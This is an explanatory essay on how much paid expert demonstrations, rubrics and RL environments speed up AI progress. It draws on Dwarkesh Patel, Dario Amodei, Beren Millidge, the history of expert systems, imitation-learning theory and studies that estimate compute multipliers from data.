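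Dwarkesh has since suggested how the taught skills could matter. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he writes that RL has produced models that can find their way around an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from mistakes. A model needs to be at least this competent before anyone will give it real work to learn from. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and pass on what it learned to later versions. If so, expert data would have helped models reach the point where they could learn without it, which is much closer to a speed-up in sense 3 than his dilemma allows.

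Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the fourth premise. When Dwarkesh put the problem to him in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he replied that Anthropic builds environments to give the model enough variety that it becomes good at tasks it has never practised, rather than to cover every skill. He compared this with early pre-training. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 trained on text from all over the web and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes and prices.

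Amodei also thinks models may need less learning on the job than Dwarkesh supposes. A model can already read about a million tokens of documents and conversation at once, which would take a person days or weeks, and adapt to what it reads. A programming model can read a company's entire codebase instead of spending six months learning it. Amodei says customers seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

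Dwarkesh answers that programmers are unusual because so much of what they need to know is already in the code. His video editors, by contrast, spend months learning what he and his audience like. When he asks a model to choose good clips from a transcript, it might do a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't help it improve as he could a person. Similarly, the senior banker's unwritten rule about growth would be missing from the bank's files.

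Amodei guessed there was an even chance that AI could do the editor's job within about one to three years. He runs a company that sells AI models, and he gave no measurement of how far its RL training carries over to new work. Dwarkesh himself calls this an open question. Researchers could test it by training one model on many more environments than another, then seeing which picks up unfamiliar tasks faster with no further training. If the extra environments helped a lot, that would be strong evidence against premise 4.

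This kind of training seems unable to teach some skills. In his June essay, Dwarkesh points out that a model can attempt a programming task a thousand times from the same starting point. Nobody can rerun an election campaign, a court case or the first five years of a business that way. An expert could write exercises about elections, but would have to judge the answers without knowing who would have won.

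### Could the taught skills produce an AI researcher?

Another way out of the dilemma is to automate AI research first. Millions of copies of a model trained for that one profession could then look for a way to make AI learn as people do.

Dwarkesh finds the plan to use human experts to bootstrap general AI "super implausible", and compares it to the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. People have been looking for a humanlike learning method for most of a century, and he doubts that a machine without a child's ability to learn will find it.

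But a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it, just as engineers who can't fly build aircraft. AI research may also suit present models better than most jobs, since much of it is writing code and running experiments on a computer. Dwarkesh's objection is stronger if the hard part is deciding which experiments are worth running, because researchers learn this partly from long experience with their own failures. In the February interview, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work at Anthropic by 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. If his estimate is right, models that can't learn on the job can still help with research, but that doesn't show they can do the part that people have failed to do.

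Dwarkesh also argues that AI companies wouldn't spend money teaching models a consultant's PowerPoint skills if they really expected to automate AI research soon, since an AI researcher doesn't need those skills. This argument seems weaker, because an AI company has to earn money now and can sell consultants a model that makes good slides while its researchers work on something else. Its spending on office skills may reflect what customers will pay for more than what the company believes about the future of AI.

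### Millidge's comparison with expert systems

Beren Millidge compares today's use of experts with an earlier attempt to build AI out of their knowledge. In August 2025, he argued roughly as follows:

1. AI companies pay experts to write questions, worked answers and tasks aimed at the particular abilities they want models to have.
2. They wouldn't need to go to so much trouble if models had the basic ability to learn that general AI requires.
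3. Covering all human knowledge and skill in this way would be extremely expensive and take a very long time.

General AI is therefore further away than models' test scores suggest, and collecting more expert data is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

Like Dwarkesh, who quotes him, Millidge argues mainly against a speed-up in sense 3. He strongly believes in a speed-up in sense 1, because he thinks better data explains much of the progress that others credit to better algorithms. The need for so much expert work made him expect general AI only slightly later, and he says he is relying more on experience in the field than on detailed evidence.

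The comparison is with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. They were the most commercially successful kind of AI in the 1980s. To build one, a programmer called a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert and turned her answers into if-then rules. For the garden tool company, one rule might be "if the company sells to households and the market is mature, then assume long-term growth of 2%".

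Some of these programs worked well within narrow limits. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It did about as well as specialists in one evaluation, but hospitals never adopted it for routine care. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to check that customers' computer orders included the right parts, and said it saved millions of dollars a year. But XCON grew to thousands of rules, and employees had to keep rewriting them as the company's products changed.

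Getting rules out of experts was notoriously difficult, a problem the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A banker may know at a glance that a forecast is too optimistic without being able to say how she knows. When a knowledge engineer presses her, she may give the textbook rule instead of describing what she does. She may then remember an exception, and a colleague may disagree with both the rule and the exception. Each new rule may also conflict with old ones, so the program becomes harder to extend as it grows.

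The most ambitious project of this kind was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. His staff set out to write down common sense knowledge in a formal language, including facts so obvious that no textbook mentions them, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. He hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough of this knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest on its own.

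Cyc was therefore an attempt at a speed-up in sense 3, in which people would do the early work and a machine would take over later. After more than three decades and well over a thousand person-years of work, it contained more than 20 million rules and facts. Businesses and government agencies found some uses for it, but it never became able to educate itself as Lenat had hoped it would. Language models later picked up a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out as rules.

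Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from failures of this sort in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use much more compute eventually does better. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those that relied on human ideas about strategy. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

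Millidge's comparison doesn't hold for how the machine gets the experts' knowledge. An expert system could use only what somebody had put into words, whereas a language model learns from what the banker does, without her having to explain it. If she always checks a forecast against last year's stock levels, the model can pick up the habit from her demonstrations even if she has never noticed it. The model can also handle a case that no rule covers, because it has learned from many similar ones. It can draw on everything it learned in pre-training, while Cyc's developers had to enter the fact that people buy lawnmowers for their gardens. In RL, the model can also find a method that no banker has shown it, as long as a grader recognises the result.

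Other parts of the comparison are stronger. A rubric is a list of hand-written rules, though it grades answers rather than producing them, and a banker who can't explain her judgement will have trouble writing one. Environments need maintenance when software or accounting standards change, much as XCON's rules did. The cost of covering small skills one by one could also be a problem, whether experts supply rules or examples. How serious it is depends on how much learning one skill improves a model at the next. In an expert system, a rule about infections didn't help with computer orders. But if learning to value companies makes a model better at auditing them, Millidge's third premise is too pessimistic.

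"The Bitter Lesson" could support either side. Amodei sees Sutton's argument as essentially the same as one he wrote himself in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including compute and the quantity, quality and breadth of data. On this view, expert data is just more material for a general method. Dwarkesh, who has interviewed Sutton, suggests that Sutton would disagree, since a machine that learned as people do wouldn't need custom environments to learn Excel. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build AI that learns continually from its own experience and not from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

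The lesson may apply differently to different kinds of expert work. A demonstration shows the model how a person does the job, and a very detailed rubric can do the same, so these are closest to the habit Sutton warned about. A task with a simple check on the result leaves the model free to search for its own method, and it can search more when the company has more compute. The history of Go suggests that human input can still be useful for a while. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it improved by playing against itself, and it beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The following year, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat that version by 100 games to none. Human examples helped DeepMind succeed sooner, which is a speed-up in sense 1, but they turned out not to be necessary. However, Go has a perfect test of who has won that takes almost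 no effort to run, and there is no such test for a company valuation.

### The limit of human skill

The ceiling argument is the simplest of the four. It says that a model that learns only from expert data can at most match the experts, so the data can speed up progress towards human skill but not far beyond it. This counts against a speed-up in sense 3. The argument is strongest for demonstrations, because a model that imitates bankers perfectly will value companies only as well as they do. It is weaker for RL, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced. If a model finds a flaw in the accounts that a banker missed, she may see that it is right, and her approval then trains the model to do something she couldn't. One model can also combine the skills of the best banker, lawyer and doctor, as no single person does. But if the model's work becomes too difficult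 for any expert to judge, experts can't reward it reliably, and someone has to find another way to tell good answers from bad ones.

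## How much computing an expert's example saves

An expert's example can save compute even if the model could eventually have learned everything in it by trial and error. The saving can be more than a thousandfold or almost nothing, depending mainly on how often the model already succeeds.

### From 100,000 attempts to about 90

A model needs at least one success in a group of RL attempts before it can learn from them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance of at least one success is therefore

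1 − (1 − p)^G.

Suppose a model can complete the garden tool valuation only once in 100,000 attempts. A group of 64 attempts has about a 0.06% chance of containing a success, so the company has to run about 1,560 groups on average, or 100,000 attempts, to get one that the model can learn from. Now suppose bankers record demonstrations, and the model imitates them until it succeeds 2% of the time. About 73% of groups then contain a success, so the company needs 1.4 groups on average, or about 90 attempts.

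| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Average number of groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 1,560 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 16 |
| 2% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 1.0 |

In this example, the demonstrations cut the compute needed for a useful group by a factor of about 1,100. If the model had already succeeded 10% of the time, they would have saved almost nothing on this measure, even if they had raised its success rate to 50%. A more even mix of successes and failures gives a somewhat clearer signal, but the company could get much the same benefit from a few more attempts. Demonstrations therefore save the most compute on tasks that the model almost never completes.

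The 2% is an assumption. If the demonstrations had raised the success rate only to 1 in 1,000, the company would still need 16 groups. Whether hiring the bankers is worthwhile also depends on the price of an attempt.

### Why long tasks need so many attempts

Very low success rates are common on long tasks. If a valuation has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole valuation about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12% of attempts, and almost every group of 64 attempts contains a success. A model with that success rate is ready for RL, so bankers don't have to bring it up to their own standard.

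*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this. It considers tasks made of n sub-problems, where the model solves each with probability p and gets a reward only for solving them all. The signal-to-noise ratio of each training update is then proportional to p^(n/2). Averaging over N attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so the number of attempts needed for a clear signal grows as 1/p^n. With 20 sub-problems and a 50% chance of solving each, this is again about a million attempts, and each additional sub-problem doubles the number.

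The gap is smaller if the model gets partial credit for the fraction of sub-problems it solves, because the signal-to-noise ratio then falls only as 1/√n. Going from 20 steps to 40 would roughly double the number of attempts needed, instead of multiplying it by a million.

Fu and colleagues use one reference solution per task to give partial credit where only the final answer is easy to check. They break the solution into intermediate results, and a second model judges how many of these each attempt has reached. An attempt that reaches the right answer by a different route still gets full credit, so the model isn't penalised for finding a better method. The researchers tested the approach by training a small model on artificial maths problems of adjustable length, measured by the number of links between the given facts and the answer.

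| Training | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Credit for progress in each part of the attempt | 65% | 42% | 19% |

Rewarding only the final answer worked as well as giving partial credit on short problems, but the model learned almost nothing that way on longer ones. The program that generated the problems also supplied the reference solutions, but a banker's finished valuation could serve the same purpose. One worked example could then guide thousands of attempts without the model ever imitating it.

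A company can also make the task easier at first. If the banker completes the first 15 of the 20 steps, a model that gets each remaining step right half the time will succeed in about 3% of its attempts. As the model improves, she leaves more steps to it. Fu and colleagues tried a similar method, which starts the model partway through a reference solution, on maths problems that a small model had failed in all 16 of its attempts. It beat ordinary RL, but their own method of giving partial credit did better.

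Both methods reduce the number of demonstrations a company needs for a hard task, but they still require a solution, which an expert has to provide if no model can.

### How mistakes build up in imitation

Demonstrations mostly show what a banker does when the work is going well. If the model enters the discount rate in the wrong cell at step three, it may face a spreadsheet unlike any in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell proved that a model that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this earlier result.

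The square comes from assuming that the model never recovers from its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils that step and all later ones. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the model loses on average about 0.5 steps in a 10-step task, 2 in a 20-step task and 7 in a 40-step task. Each doubling of the length almost quadruples the loss. If the model could recover immediately, it would lose only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 steps.

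Ross and colleagues propose a way to teach a model to recover from its mistakes. The model attempts the task itself, and the expert records what she would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add her answers to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the process. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than the square of the length. The method beat ordinary imitation in two video games, including a racing game in which the expert was a person.

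For the valuation, this would mean asking bankers to repair the model's half-finished spreadsheets as well as build clean ones. The drawback is that the bankers must remain available throughout training. One reason to follow imitation with RL is that RL gives the model some of the same practice without them, because it trains on the model's own attempts, including those in which it made a mistake and recovered.

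Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that mistakes don't have to build up this badly. They study models that use the same parameters at every step and learn by maximising the probability of the expert's actions, as language models do. If such a model can in principle reproduce the expert, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, provided the task's maximum score stays fixed. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make imitation worse. The results for generating text were similar but less clear.

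Real bankers are less consistent. One may check the tax rate before forecasting sales, and another afterwards. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary like this and each step is scored separately, the quadratic growth can return in the worst case. So imitation may work well on long tasks, but a company can't assume that it will.

### When expert help cuts the search exponentially

The strongest theoretical result in favour of experts comes from *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017). The paper describes a tree of left-or-right choices where only the endings carry a penalty, and learning the penalty for one ending reveals nothing about the others. With 20 choices there are about a million endings, and an RL method has to search through them by trial and error. If an expert can state the lowest penalty achievable on each side of a fork, each answer rules out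 half the remaining endings, so 20 answers are enough to find the best one.

Sun and colleagues measure the difference by the total loss from a model's mistakes while learning. For RL, this loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of situations in the tree. With the expert's help, it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that number, an exponential saving. Most of the saving remains if the expert's estimates are noisy but right on average.

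The result requires an expert who is the best possible, who knows how good each alternative is as well as which one she would choose, and who can be consulted in any situation the model reaches. A recorded demonstration meets at most the first of these conditions. A banker who corrects the model's attempts comes closer, but she could rarely put a number on every alternative. Real tasks are also easier to learn by trial and error than the tree is, since a model that has valued one company has learned something about valuing the next. For tasks in general, Sun and colleagues expect a smaller saving, which grows as a power of the number of situations rather than exponentially.

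They also ran a practical comparison in which a small neural network had to work out the structure of handwritten algebra from images, using 400 sets of equations. The score is the share of links between symbols that it identified correctly.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| RL alone | 0.26 |
| Imitation alone | 0.81 |
| Imitation, then RL | 0.83 |
| Expert guidance on the network's own attempts | 0.92 |

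RL alone did far worse than any method that used an expert. The margins of error, around 0.1, are too large to show whether RL added anything after imitation. The "expert" was a program with access to the right answers, which is better and more patient than any person would be.

### InstructGPT and the compute-equivalent gain

The best-known measurement of what human data can save comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test rather than for professional skill. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked several of the model's answers. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which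 answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for RL.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Ouyang and colleagues gave the largest model the same training using less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had spent on pre-training GPT-3.

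In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) express results like this as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a company would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. People in the industry often call this a compute multiplier. For example, if demonstrations raise a model's test score from 40% to 55%, and reaching 55% without them would have taken five times as much training compute, the gain is 5.

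Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's gain at more than 3,900 times for following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language tests, but found no gain on many tests. The first figure is so high partly because extra pre-training is a poor way to teach a model to follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a reasonable continuation of a question is sometimes another question. A small number of examples could correct that, but couldn't teach the model much about a subject such as chemistry.

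Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from a project in which people judged 800,000 individual steps of solutions to maths problems. OpenAI used the judgements to train a model that picks the best of many solutions, and the score rose by about 8 percentage points compared with judging only the final answers. A model pre-trained with 200 times as much compute scored about 20 points higher, so they estimated that the judgements were equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Even at five seconds per step, the judging would have taken more than 1,100 hours.

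These estimates come from other researchers' published results, and they leave out the cost of labour. Each also applies to a particular test, so an eightfold gain in competition maths doesn't make a model as good at everything else as one trained with eight times the compute.

### A thousand examples, often written by models

By 2025 researchers were getting large improvements from about a thousand examples. A Stanford-led team made a model called s1 by training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on the AIME 2024, a 30-question American school maths competition, rose from 27% to 50%, or to 57% when the researchers forced it to think longer. They had chosen the questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A version trained on the whole pool got one more question right but took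 more than 50 times as much compute to train. A version trained on 1,000 questions chosen at random scored only 37%.

However, Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning in s1's examples. People mainly contributed the method for choosing good questions, which is researchers' work rather than experts'. A similar project, LIMO, reached 57% on the same competition with 817 examples, drawing on solutions by both people and models.

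Examples can be this effective when pre-training has already covered the subject and the model mainly needs to learn how to work through a long problem. The pre-training of Alibaba's model included a great deal of mathematics. A thousand examples might help less with a model that lacks the necessary knowledge, such as a bank's unwritten rule about growth rates.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pre-trained model, without worked examples. The model's score on the same competition rose from 16% to 71%. The formula would predict this, because at a success rate of 16% almost every group of 64 attempts contains a success, so the model had little need for demonstrations to start learning. That rate is an average, though, and the model may never have solved the hardest problems. R1-Zero is also weak evidence about tasks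 that a model completes only once in 100,000 attempts.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek began training its main model, R1, on a few thousand worked examples, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that people had tidied up. R1 scored 80% on the competition. It did much better than R1-Zero in competitive programming, with a rating of 2,029 against 1,444. DeepSeek also added other stages of training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the examples.

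DeepSeek compared imitation with RL more directly on a smaller model. The model reached 47% with RL alone and 73% when it imitated about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with DeepSeek's larger models. Examples from a stronger teacher can therefore replace a large amount of RL. But this teacher was itself a model that had needed a great deal of RL, and few companies could get 800,000 examples of that quality from people.

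Imitation can also do harm. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a model to imitate solutions that Gemini had written. The model's score on the AIME 2025 fell from 51% to 10%, even though its chance of solving a training problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 29% to 61%. It had probably learned those particular solutions at the expense of an approach that already worked well for it. Ordinary RL on the same problems raised the AIME score to 56%.

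The contrast with s1 suggests that examples help most when they show the model a better way of working than its own. Fu and colleagues didn't follow the imitation with RL, which might have repaired some of the damage. A company that hires bankers to make demonstrations has reason to test a small batch before buying a large one, since a model that already works well may get worse by imitating them.

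All these experiments used maths, science or programming problems with answers that are easy to check. Office work could give a larger saving, since models contain less information about how people do it and may start with lower success rates. But imitation could also fail more often there, because two good bankers may build quite different spreadsheets.

### Does RL add abilities or draw out old ones?

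Researchers disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If RL can add abilities by itself, experts mainly save compute. Otherwise, someone has to supply the missing abilities through demonstrations or other data.

The usual test is to give each model many attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University found that RL-trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but that the originals caught up and often overtook them when each had hundreds of attempts. They concluded that RL had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had made some solutions harder to reach. Researchers at Nvidia replied later that year that a small model, after much longer RL on more varied tasks, solved puzzles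 that the original model had failed at every attempt.

The results from Fu and colleagues are mixed. Ordinary RL raised the model's single-attempt score on the AIME 2025 from 51% to 56%, while its eight-attempt score fell from 74% to 73%, which looks like RL drawing out abilities the model already had. On another competition, training with partial credit raised the single-attempt score from 35% to 38% and the eight-attempt score from 57% to 60%, as one would expect if RL were adding new abilities. But these differences are small, and eight attempts are too few to show what a model can't do.

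Part of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has less than a 0.01% chance of solving the problem in eight attempts, but a 99% chance in 500,000. If RL raises its success rate to 50%, a researcher who allowed eight attempts would conclude that RL had created a new ability, while one who allowed 500,000 would conclude that the model already had it. For a bank, the ability would be new, because its staff couldn't check 500,000 spreadsheets to find the good ones.

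The distinction matters more when a model has practically no chance of succeeding by trial and error. It might find the right order for building a spreadsheet that way, but it is very unlikely to find the rule that a particular bank never assumes growth above 2%. RL can teach that rule only if the grader enforces it, which requires an expert to have put the rule into the grader.

RL does seem to make some longer work possible. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that models trained with more RL can do tasks, including many of METR's software tasks, that earlier models couldn't do however much compute they used while answering. RL does this largely by teaching a model to make good use of long reasoning and many actions, so the model may be combining skills it already had.

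### Ord's estimate of the cost of RL

The value of an expert's example also depends on how much RL compute the same improvement would take. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that raising a model's score on a typical test from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

He got this figure from charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. In one, letting the model think for longer, with 100 times as much compute per answer, raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In another, 100 times as much RL compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added roughly half as many points, so the full rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 is consistent with this, since 10,000 times as much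 RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

These gains required little extra compute at first because companies were using so little for RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought leading companies were close to that point. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before scaling RL further would require a large increase in total compute.

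Epoch AI replies that the evidence is thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on one company's charts, and details that outsiders can't see can change such slopes considerably. Epoch AI cites a much smaller experiment in which one RL method raised scores more than twice as much as another for each tenfold increase in compute. It also thinks that better and more varied tasks have probably made RL more efficient since o1 and o3. Much of the work since then has gone into new fields rather than getting the most out of maths and programming.

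Ord's figure of 60 points for 10,000 times the compute works out to 15 points for each tenfold increase. If that is roughly right, experts could save compute in two ways. Their demonstrations could raise a model's starting score, and a rise from 20% to 35% would save a factor of ten in RL compute, but only once. They could also provide better tasks, so that each later increase in compute raises the score more. If better tasks doubled the gain to 30 points for each tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000.

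The second effect would matter much more for the pace of progress, but the evidence for it is weaker. The experiment that Epoch AI cites compares training methods, and Epoch AI does not measure the effect of better tasks alone. Even if better tasks did make RL more efficient, researchers' designs may have helped more than experts' knowledge.

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily up to the middle of 2026, but this doesn't show whether better tasks and methods were making up for the growing amount of computing RL needs. The rise also fits Ord's forecast of another jump or two.

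## How much of recent progress came from expert data

How much more experts could add depends partly on their share of recent gains. Doubling the effect of their work would raise the rate of progress by half if that work produced half of those gains, but by only a tenth if it produced a tenth. Researchers have measured the gains from better data in general, but most of the data they studied didn't come from paid experts.

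### Old and new text, old and new models

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that separates improvements in data from improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly published model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was drawn from far more of the web and filtered much more carefully.

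Dwarkesh and Han trained small models from scratch, pairing 2019 recipes with 2025 text and 2025 recipes with 2019 text, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP for each model. They couldn't compare the models on text prediction because the training text differed, so they used ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

Each compute multiplier comes from curves of score against compute, one for each recipe or collection, using the best model size found at each budget. The multiplier is the ratio between the amounts of compute at which two curves first reach a reference score. For example, if a model needs 10^19 FLOP to reach that score with the old text and 8.3 × 10^17 with the new text, the new text has a multiplier of 12.

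| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better text | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The 15 comes from compounding the joint yearly rate over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so they overlap a good deal when measured in compute. Dwarkesh and Han describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each collection explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But an extra point can take more compute at one score level than at another, so effects that add in scores may not multiply in compute. The overlap also means that no single percentage describes data's share of progress. Starting from 2019, better text alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of 12, but adding it after the better recipe cuts it by a factor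 of only about 4.

The experiment's small scale may overstate how much data contributed. Spam does more harm to a small model because it has less capacity, while a large model can train on much more mediocre text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. The experiment also captures little of the benefit of inventions that make large training runs possible, such as methods that keep a run on thousands of chips from breaking down. Dwarkesh and Han add that their figure for model recipes is less certain than its error bars suggest, since they could do only limited tuning of each recipe.

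Dwarkesh and Han write that they didn't test examples made by human experts, text generated by models, or new high-quality sources, so their results don't measure how much expert data contributed. Most of their collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Researchers achieved the improvement largely by finding better ways to extract and filter existing pages. Greenblatt remarked to Dwarkesh and Han that automated researchers could just test changes of this kind by experiment. The finding that pre-training progress came mostly from data is therefore compatible with experts having contributed almost nothing to it.

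The tests might also have missed a contribution from expert data. One of the collections, the Pile, includes medical papers, legal opinions and patents, but models trained on it seemed to do much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. Dwarkesh and Han extrapolated the Pile's multiplier, but they suggest that such material helped little with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English prose. Those questions wouldn't show much about the value of a banker's demonstrations either.

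### Other ways to divide up software progress

"Software progress" is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, whether from better methods or better data. A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter, writing in a personal capacity, estimates it at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it would need about a million times less compute for the same result. The writer doubts that changes in model design can explain so large a drop.

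He offers two explanations and thinks both matter. One is better data, including text generated by stronger models to train weaker ones. The other is that a few inventions save more compute the larger the model is. A company that adopts one of these inventions and then trains bigger models appears to make software progress every year, even if it invents nothing else.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for the second explanation. They started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual improvements from a small model, they found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, and found that the Transformer's advantage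 grew with scale. By extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and quantity of data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for a gain of about 1,300 times, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

That leaves a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues say better data selection might explain this gap, but so could several other things, including errors in their extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data themselves. They roughly estimate from other people's work that data gave a gain of up to threefold, though one research team claims a tenfold gain from its own collection.

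Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress into five parts:

- better learning algorithms, which he thinks have saved less than tenfold since 2018 apart from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction
- techniques that let a model work with much longer documents
- engineering that gets more out of a particular set of chips, and which eventually reaches a ceiling
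- better data, including paid experts' work, text written by models, and filtering
- changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as RL, images and the use of tools

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit, and didn't measure them. He also says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model.

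| Account | Gain credited to data | The data in question |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh and Han | 12 times, 2019 to 2025 | Filtered web text |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Up to 3 times, 2012 to 2023 | Mostly web text, from other studies |
| Byrnes | 8 times, GPT-2 to nanochat | Filtered educational web pages |

Byrnes thinks expert data has contributed to progress in the best models, because companies wouldn't otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on it. But he doesn't know how large its effect is.

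### The gains after pre-training

Experts contribute mostly to post-training, the stages after pre-training in which a model is trained on demonstrations and with reinforcement learning. Apart from what they contribute through licensed or commissioned text, their share of progress therefore can't be much larger than post-training's share.

For a while, post-training seems to have accounted for a very large share of progress. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came only from post-training and more RL compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes a recent acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models.

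OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures for pre-training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. But the commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If the measure is sound, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 happened after pre-training, though the commentary also mentions doubts about whether a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens has distorted the graph.

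Expert data could have mattered most in this period, but better RL methods and far more RL compute also contributed to the post-training gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, improved greatly at mathematics without any demonstrations. These sources contain no estimate of how much smaller OpenAI's gains would have been if its own staff and models had written the tasks.

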